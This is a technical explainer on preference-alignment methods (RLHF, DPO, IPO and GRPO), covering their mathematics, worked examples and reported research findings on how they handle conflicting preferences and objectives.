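# GRPO and DPO as preference-alignment methods, and their limits when objectives conflict

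## How human judgements become a training target

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods of training a language model to behave as people want. Researchers mostly at Stanford University published DPO in 2023, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024. Both methods reduce the quality of a response to a single number and make responses with a high number more likely. But people disagree about what makes a response good, and the qualities they look for can conflict, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on what the number measures. Both methods grew out of an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and share its mathematics.

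### Post-training and the RLHF pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then ran on into state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

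Post-training is all training after pretraining. Lambert divides it into three parts. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is best. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest part, uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DPO belongs to preference fine-tuning, while GRPO works with either human preferences or automatic checks.

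Researchers call the model in training a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the prompt x is the situation, a whole response y is the action, and the policy π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Suppose somebody asks, "There's a wasps' nest under my roof. How do I get rid of it?" The model might explain how to spray the nest in most samples and recommend a pest controller in the rest, and post-training shifts those proportions.

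The standard RLHF pipeline has three steps, and its best-known version is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT:

1. Labellers wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.
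3. The language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

A frozen copy of the model from step 1 serves as the reference policy, and later training should not move the model too far from it. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

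The basic unit of data in step 2 is the preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label marking the one somebody preferred. Comparisons are practical because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert answer themselves.

### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison gives an order, but training needs a quantity. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a reward r and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

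P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ(r_A − r_B). Suppose response A explains how to treat the wasps' nest and warns about stings, and has a reward of 2. Response B gives the same instructions without the warning and has a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, which means people should prefer A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88, and a gap of zero would mean an even split. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73, because only the difference matters.

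Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, inferring rewards from the labellers' choices. The model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each preference pair, training computes the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the preferred response and r_l that of the other. In the wasp example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so the less expected choice changes the rewards more. Over many pairs, training adjusts the rewards until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as the model allows. If 73 per cent of judgements favour A, the gap between the two rewards settles near 1.

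That last step assumes that all labellers judge by the same underlying reward, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the preference homogeneity assumption. When labellers disagree, the Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as a sign that two responses are close in quality and that each judgement involves some chance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, reports significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task in much the same way. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between labellers of 68 per cent in a well-known summarisation project and 72 per cent for InstructGPT. The assumption may be harmless when labellers disagree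 merely because they are careless or tired, but not when they want different things.

### Chasing reward without straying too far

Training a policy only for the highest average reward causes two problems. Korbak and colleagues explain that the policy that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie, and loses all other variety. This would happen even with a perfect reward. A learned reward adds a second problem, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and an unconstrained policy can start producing text for which the scores are unreliable.

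RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. To compute it, take the responses that the current policy gives, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference policy. The result is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving: a large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

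This objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gave to a response by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution, so it is highest when the two are identical and the divergence is zero. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A response to which the reference policy gave zero probability therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

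How strongly the policy favours a response depends on the training setting β as well as on how people voted. In a simple case, the two wasp responses are the only ones possible, the reference policy gives A, the one with the warning, 20 per cent of the time, and the rewards are still 2 and 1. With β at 1, the best policy gives A about 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 65 per cent, and at 0.1 it is 99.98 per cent, even though the labellers favoured A by only 73 to 27.

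*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks, since both lead to the same objective and solution. Real training runs only approximate this solution because PPO and GRPO optimise stand-ins for the exact objective. A trained model can therefore fall short of the best policy even when the reward is right.

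### Conflict between people and conflict between aims

Different people would want different answers to the earlier question about the wasps. A homeowner who has dealt with nests before wants only instructions. Someone allergic to stings would rather have a professional's number, and a keen gardener may not want the wasps killed at all. This is conflict between people, and there may be no response that all of them would choose.

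The homeowner wants an answer that is complete, short and safe to follow. Each added warning makes the answer safer but longer, and leaving out the ladder work makes it safer but less complete. This conflict between one person's aims would remain even if everyone had identical tastes.

*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) starts from both kinds of conflict, between aims and between people, and notes how they combine: people who care about the same qualities may still weigh them differently. The two kinds call for different remedies. One person can, at least in principle, settle how much brevity to give up for safety, but when people's wishes compete, somebody has to decide whose count and for how much. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their 40 contractors and the researchers themselves.

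A preference pair does not record which kind of conflict lay behind it. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) observe in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a labeller may prefer a response because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or simply shorter, but the label records only the choice. Some datasets score each quality separately, so researchers can count how often two qualities favour different responses. In HelpSteer, which has human scores, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in under 3 per cent of the pairs that both scores could rank, while helpfulness and brevity did so in 77 per cent. Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in more than half of another dataset, BeaverTails.

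### Several objectives, one score

An objective is one quality to improve, such as accuracy, brevity or harmlessness. The table gives three possible responses to the wasp question, with invented scores out of ten on two objectives. The last three columns show weighted sums of the two scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | 80% on helpfulness | 10% on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
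| Full instructions, including ladder work, no warnings | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | **7.8** | 3.6 |
| Treatment from the ground, with warnings | 7 | 8 | **7.5** | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| Refusal, with advice to call a professional | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | **8.3** |

A scalarisation is any rule that turns scores on several objectives into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum, which is linear. Each response in the table wins under one of the three weightings. The scores are the same each time, so only the choice of weights changes the winner.

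Some responses can be ranked without weighting the objectives. A rambling version of the middle response, which scored 6 and 8, would be less helpful than the original and no safer, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to prefer it. The original Pareto-dominates the rambling version, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three responses in the table are on it, because switching from any one to another improves one score and lowers the other.

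Being on the front is by itself a weak recommendation. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. It was the most harmless of the models compared and the least helpful, much like the refusal in the table.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that engineers who write a single reward in advance have to guess both other people's preferences and how the weights on different objectives will change behaviour. Engineers usually train, look at the result and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable, which leaves most of the possible compromises unseen. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, add that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than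 to choose among real alternatives, and that the difficulty is greatest for a committee whose members have different agendas. Conflict between the members then becomes a dispute over the weights.

Zhou and colleagues think a single score is reasonable when the objectives are measurable, comparable with one another, stable across situations and open to legitimate trade-offs. Code that either passes or fails its tests comes close to meeting these conditions. They give privacy as a counterexample. A response that leaks private data should not become acceptable because it is otherwise very helpful, but a weighted sum allows that trade-off if the helpfulness score is high enough.

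### What DPO and GRPO removed

DPO and GRPO simplify different parts of the RLHF pipeline. DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the exact solution above to train the policy directly on preference pairs, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO in work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO keeps the reward model, the reference policy and the KL penalty but replaces PPO's value model, a second network about the size of the policy that estimates the expected reward, with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

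## How DPO learns from pairs without a separate reward model

DPO merges the reward-fitting and policy-training steps of the RLHF pipeline. The closed-form solution gives the best policy for a given reward, and DPO rearranges it to give the reward for which a particular policy would be best. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly until the reward it implies matches the comparisons.

### Deriving the loss

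Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the closed-form solution and rearrange it to put the reward on the left:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term depends on how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference policy. The second term is a practical obstacle, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt and nobody can compute it exactly. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

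P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the response that the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one. The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward, written r̂. With it, the DPO loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)

This is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output.

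The earlier wasp example shows that the substitution works. With β at 1, the best policy raised the probability of the answer with a warning from 20 per cent to about 40 and lowered that of the other answer from 80 per cent to about 60. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are roughly 0.7 and −0.3. They differ by 1, as do the original rewards of 2 and 1.

The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

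gradient = −β · σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The σ factor weights each pair by how badly the implicit rewards misorder it. This weight starts at one half, when the policy and the reference policy are identical. It rises towards 1 if the other response's implicit reward grows well above the preferred response's, and falls towards 0 in the opposite case. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The β in front scales the whole step.

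Each step needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to two existing responses, so the policy does not have to generate text during training. In the original method, the reference policy produces the pairs and people label them, but many projects reuse public datasets of responses from other models. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. The models tested had at most 6 billion parameters.

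### How a 70 per cent majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and 70 per cent prefer the first. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.7, which requires a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the implicit rewards. That gap is β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, so at the optimum

new odds = reference odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

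With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 2.33 to the tenth power, about 4,800. If the reference policy gave the two responses equal probability, the trained policy would generate the first rather than the second 99.98 per cent of the time. With β at 1, it would do so 70 per cent of the time, which matches the first response's share of the votes.

This amplification also occurs in RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO when the rewards and β are the same. Annotators in the minority will almost never get the kind of answer they wanted.

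The multiplier applies to the reference policy's odds, so a strong initial bias can survive training. If the reference policy favoured the second response by 10,000 to 1, the optimum at β = 0.1 would still favour it by about 2 to 1. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore judge DPO's accuracy on a pair by whether the odds moved toward the preferred response, not by which response ended up more probable.

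The figure of 4,800 also assumes plentiful labels and training that reaches the optimum. Real datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out. With one label, the observed majority is 100 per cent, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and is lowest when the losing response has a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Three annotators drawn from the 70/30 population would all choose the first response about a third of the time, with the same result.

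Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that standard RLHF is less exposed to this problem. Its reward model would also need infinite rewards to fit unanimous labels, but in practice regularisation keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this regularisation because it has no separate reward model.

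Stopping early has the opposite effect. A run that covered only half the distance to the optimum in log-odds would multiply the odds by 69 instead of 4,800. How far a run gets depends partly on β, which scales the gradient as well as setting the optimum. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several values of β at one learning rate. The model hardly moved from the reference policy at the smallest values, moved furthest at 0.002 and moved less at 0.01, although in theory the smallest β allows the largest departure. The runs used plain gradient descent, and the adaptive optimisers that most projects use hide much of the effect until β is very small. Still, a low β in a published recipe does not establish that the model came near the theoretical optimum.

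It is also hard to know when to stop training. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn that the loss on held-out pairs only loosely tracks the quality of the text a model generates. Their method trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and builds the final policy from the lowest probability that any of them gives each response, which limits the effect of one policy's overconfidence. It outperformed ordinary DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

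### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different objective, identity preference optimisation (IPO), to keep the KL penalty effective when labels are unanimous. IPO maximises

average probability of beating a comparison response − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the comparison response comes from the same source as the responses in the dataset. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO amount to maximising the log-odds of winning instead. Log-odds stretch the scale near certainty: raising a response's chance of winning from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.70, while raising it from 50 to 60 per cent adds only 0.41. IPO uses the probability unchanged (hence "identity"), so the second improvement counts for ten times as much as the first.

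IPO can also learn directly from pairs. If h is the change in the log-odds of the preferred response against the other, relative to the reference policy, the loss is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Each label pulls h towards a fixed target, whereas DPO's loss always rewards a wider gap. In the 70/30 case, seven labels in ten pull h towards 1/(2β) and the other three pull it towards −1/(2β), so it settles at their average, 0.2/β. The table shows the resulting multiplier on the odds for two responses that appear equally often in the data.

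| β | DPO, 70% majority | DPO, unanimous | IPO, 70% majority | IPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | unlimited | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | unlimited | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | unlimited | 7.4 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 23 million | unlimited | 55 | 22,000 |

The 70 per cent columns exaggerate the difference between DPO and IPO. IPO's score runs only from 0 to 1, so the same β keeps its model closer to the reference model. A smaller β would let it move further. The unanimous columns are the better argument for IPO, because no choice of β helps DPO there.

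The original evidence came from toy problems with a few possible responses and no language model. In one of them, DPO put all its probability on a single response at every β tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO restrains only the ratio between the two responses in a pair, so both could become far less probable together without increasing the loss.

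IPO still gives each response a single number, its average chance of beating other responses. Shirali and colleagues identify that number as a Borda count, a score used in voting, and show that DPO's implicit rewards rank responses in the same order.

### What the labels leave out

A preference label is the same whether the labeller barely cared or thought the other response was dangerous. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference is instead estimated from how many labellers share it. The implied reward gap is therefore enormous if everyone prefers the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, but only 0.85 if 70 per cent prefer the version with a warning that could save a life.

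Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this loss of information can greatly worsen results even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. They model post-training as choosing which of a pretrained model's existing strategies to apply to each query, when the model cannot tell all queries apart. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, some set of goals leads to a result far short of the best attainable. The ratio between the best attainable result and the actual one can grow with the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, but the mechanism is plausible. A cautious strategy that is never the best on any one query can lose most comparisons and still do the most good overall, because it avoids disasters. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suspect that comparisons penalise reasoning in which a model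 checks its work and backtracks, since the extra steps look unnecessary on easy problems.

The pairs also don't record why a labeller chose an answer. If a labeller picks an answer about wasps because it warns about stings, DPO raises the probability of the whole answer, including its length, its tone and any mistakes the labeller overlooked. Only other pairs in which those features occur separately can correct this. The labels are also usually anonymous, so two people with opposite preferences can't be distinguished from one person who is undecided. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can recover people's average reward from such data.

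The dataset also omits nearly all possible responses. In RLHF, if the policy drifts towards strange text, the reward model still scores that text, but the DPO loss contains only the two responses in each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* shows that, under simplified assumptions, a policy can minimise this loss while putting almost all its probability on responses that never appeared in the data.

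### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred response from 20 per cent to 10, and that of the rejected response from 10 per cent to 1. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 10, so the DPO loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. The total probability of all other responses rises from 70 per cent to 89.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. They looked for it in a deliberately simple setting, training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. The preferred answer's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at some point in training. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of that probability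 moved to harmless variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

This happens because the model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The words that become more probable are those whose representations lie in the direction of the difference between the two, and that direction may have little to do with the meaning of either word.

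In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals in over 70 per cent of the pairs. After training, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the same requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Rates on held-out requests fell similarly.

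This training did not reward helpfulness, so a conflict between helpfulness and safety cannot have caused the damage. Such a conflict is therefore only one possible explanation when a model becomes less safe after DPO on mixed data.

Razin and colleagues prevented the decline in refusals by filtering the training data. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were, and training on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusals. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer also stopped the decline, but raised refusals less. Switching to IPO does not solve the problem, since displacement also appeared with IPO in the one-word experiments.

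### When no setting of the model fits

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response shifts others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the misspecified case, in which no available policy has an implicit reward that matches the true one. DPO then fits the closest match it can, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

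Their example has three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, equally probable at the start. The model has a single adjustable parameter, and increasing it makes the middle response more probable and the best one less probable. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, DPO increases the parameter, because that is the only way to fit those comparisons. With β at 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.85.

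More labels would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. RLHF with an accurate reward would move the parameter in the opposite direction, because it would account for the effect on all three responses. DPO would do the same if most of the comparisons were between the best response and the middle one, so its result depends on which pairs are collected.

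Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a correction to the implicit reward of each training response to account for whatever the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. The model scored 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO. Because exam questions have right answers, the gain is evidence about the network's limits, not about conflicting preferences.

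A bigger network can reduce the mismatch that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not the one that Wills and colleagues study, in which people's preferences do not fit any set of scores. If 70 per cent prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, then under the Bradley–Terry model 84 per cent must prefer A to C, because reward gaps add up. If the real figure is 70 per cent, no three rewards can reproduce all three results, even though the majorities agree on the order A, B, C. Wills and colleagues measure this inconsistency across sets of three responses and prove that it sets a minimum for DPO's error, provided the preferences and scores stay within bounds. A larger model and more data reduce other sources of error but cannot lower that minimum.

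Such inconsistency can arise even when everyone is rational. Shirali and colleagues prove that when groups of people each follow the Bradley–Terry model but with different rewards, their pooled choices generally do not follow it.

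## How GRPO learns from scores compared within a group

DPO trains on pairs of responses that have already been judged. In GRPO, the model writes new responses throughout training, so the method needs a reward that can score them. GRPO compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

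### One training step

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about the wasps' nest. A simple checker gives 1 to an answer that warns about stings and 0 to one that doesn't. Only the first answer has a warning, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The four answers form a group, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

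Here G is the number of responses in the group. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The first answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and the other three each have an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If all four answers had warned about stings, or none had, every advantage would be zero and the checker's scores would have no effect on the model.

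Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise. The simplest reinforcement-learning methods multiply each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. With rewards of 11, 10, 10 and 10, such a method would push all four responses up almost equally, and the better one would pull ahead only slowly over many samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. Probabilities sum to one, so the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero, and they still do when multiplied by a constant. PPO gets its baseline from the value model, while GRPO uses the group's mean.

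Next comes the update. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token in a response receives that response's advantage. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. GRPO maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token in the first wasp answer gains nothing further once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. A token in one of the other answers gains nothing further once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The limits prevent one batch of samples from moving the policy too far, but they matter only when training makes several updates from the same batch. The original experiments in *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and the clipping had no effect.

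Finally, GRPO subtracts β times a penalty for each token:

D = π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

This is an estimate of the KL divergence. It is 0.19 if the token's probability has doubled and 0.31 if it has halved. The PPO version of RLHF includes the penalty in the reward, but GRPO keeps it separate, so the penalty does not affect the advantages.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, a β of 0.04 and about 144,000 mathematics questions. Its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on the harder MATH set. When the model tried a problem several times, its most common answer was right more often than before GRPO, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. GRPO apparently made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems.

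### The reward comes from elsewhere

GRPO computes advantages from rewards it is given and does not learn preferences itself. The rewards can come from a checker, a reward model or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading a response. *DeepSeekMath* used a reward model trained on automatic checks of correctness. Later projects often use the checks directly as the reward.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using GRPO to train the model on reasoning, tool use and general human preferences in a single stage. The reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks combined a rule-based score for the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, another language model graded each response against a rubric written for that prompt.

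Any decision about how much accuracy to trade for brevity is therefore already built into the reward when GRPO begins. In the wasp example, an answer with reckless advice about ladders and one line about stings would receive the full 1.73, because the checker looks only for the warning. Sampling more answers would not reveal the problem. If the reward comes from a model fitted to human comparisons, training also depends on that model's Bradley–Terry assumption, which GRPO itself does not require.

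### Two responses and the sign of the difference

GRPO also normalizes rewards within each group, so adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 therefore produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that a group of two responses loses even more. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the division always gives 1 for the better response and −1 for the worse:

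| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 and −1 |

When a group has only two responses, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so GRPO becomes pairwise comparison. A reward gap of 0.02 moves the policy as much as a gap of 0.8, even though the smaller gap may be pure error if the reward comes from an imprecise model. Larger groups preserve more information, but the overall scale is still lost. For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give different advantages from 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 because their relative spacing differs.

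Papers disagree about the size of the two advantages because there are two formulas for the standard deviation. One divides the sum of squared differences by the number of responses, G, and the other divides it by G − 1. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantages as 0.71 and −0.71, which is the result of dividing by G − 1. With two responses, this makes the standard deviation 1.41 times as large. It would also change the earlier advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.5 and −0.5. The choice of formula rescales every group of the same size equally, so it acts like a small change in the learning rate and in β. At 64 responses, the difference is under 1 per cent.

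### Where training settles

RLHF has an exact solution, in which the reference policy's probabilities are multiplied by exp(r / β) and rescaled. Vojnovic and Yun looked for the equivalent in GRPO. They analysed its stationary policies, meaning policies that a further training step would leave unchanged. For every response that keeps some probability, the result is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) / (1 − Ā(y) / β)

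where Ā(y) is the average advantage of response y in groups whose other members come from the same policy π. (Their formula also subtracts the average of Ā over the policy's responses, but that is zero because the advantages in each group sum to zero.)

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because it determines which responses y is compared with. As a good response becomes more common, it is compared with copies of itself more often, so its average advantage shrinks. Training settles when every response the policy can still produce has an average advantage below β.

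GRPO's formula also has a different shape, which reduces the probability of poor responses less than RLHF would for equally low scores. With β at 0.04, a response with an average advantage of −1 keeps 1/26 of its original probability under GRPO. With the same numbers, RLHF's exponential rule would multiply the probability by about 10⁻¹¹ before rescaling.

The penalty causes this difference. RLHF's penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is an average over the current policy's responses. A change in the policy affects it in two ways, by altering the probability ratio for each response and by altering which responses the policy gives. GRPO has already drawn its samples when it computes the gradient, so it accounts only for the first effect. When the samples come from the current policy, the penalty's value is right on average but its gradient is wrong. With respect to the probability of one response, the gradients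 are:

- for KL(π ‖ π_ref), log(π / π_ref) + 1
- for GRPO's penalty, 1 − π_ref / π

Apart from the constant 1, which does not affect the solution, the second is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Vojnovic and Yun call this the reverse KL divergence. (*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses "reverse KL" for the original direction, but also describes GRPO's gradient as a biased estimate of the intended one.) If a response has become a hundred times rarer than under the reference policy, π_ref / π is 100, while the logarithm of that ratio is only 4.6. GRPO's penalty therefore strongly discourages making a response very rare. When a response becomes more likely than under the reference policy, the penalty's gradient never exceeds 1, so it does little to stop a favoured response from becoming more dominant.

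For a prompt with only two possible responses, the equation has an explicit solution. Let p be the reference policy's probability for the better response. Let γ be the share of comparisons that this response wins minus the share it loses. For groups of two, its final probability is

½ · [ 1 − β/γ + √( (1 − β/γ)² + 4 · (β/γ) · p ) ]

If the reward always ranks the two responses the same way, γ is 1, whatever the gap between the rewards. As groups grow very large, the advantage approaches the reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the policy's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying β by it. As the policy concentrates on one response, its rewards vary less and the penalty weakens, which allows the policy to concentrate further.

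The next table shows the final probability of the better of two responses that start out equally likely, calculated from these formulas with a β of 0.04. That value was the default in a popular training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper.

| Rewards | RLHF solution | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | over 99.99% | 98.0% | 99.96% |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 62% | 98.0% | 99.96% |

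RLHF treats the second pair as nearly a tie, but GRPO treats it the same as the first. The starting probability also matters little. If the reference policy gave the better response only 1 per cent of the time, GRPO with groups of two would still raise that to about 96 per cent. In practice, though, a very rare response may never appear in a group.

The analysis also covers rewards that vary from one comparison to the next. If the better response wins 70 per cent of the time, γ, the difference between its win and loss rates, is 0.4. A model that starts out equally likely to give either response then ends up giving the better one about 95 per cent of the time. With groups of two, GRPO maximises the chance that a response beats one from the model's own recent policy. IPO is similar, but its comparison responses come from a fixed source.

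These results describe where training would stop if the network could represent any policy. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, which is reasonable for small updates. They did not train any models to test the predictions.

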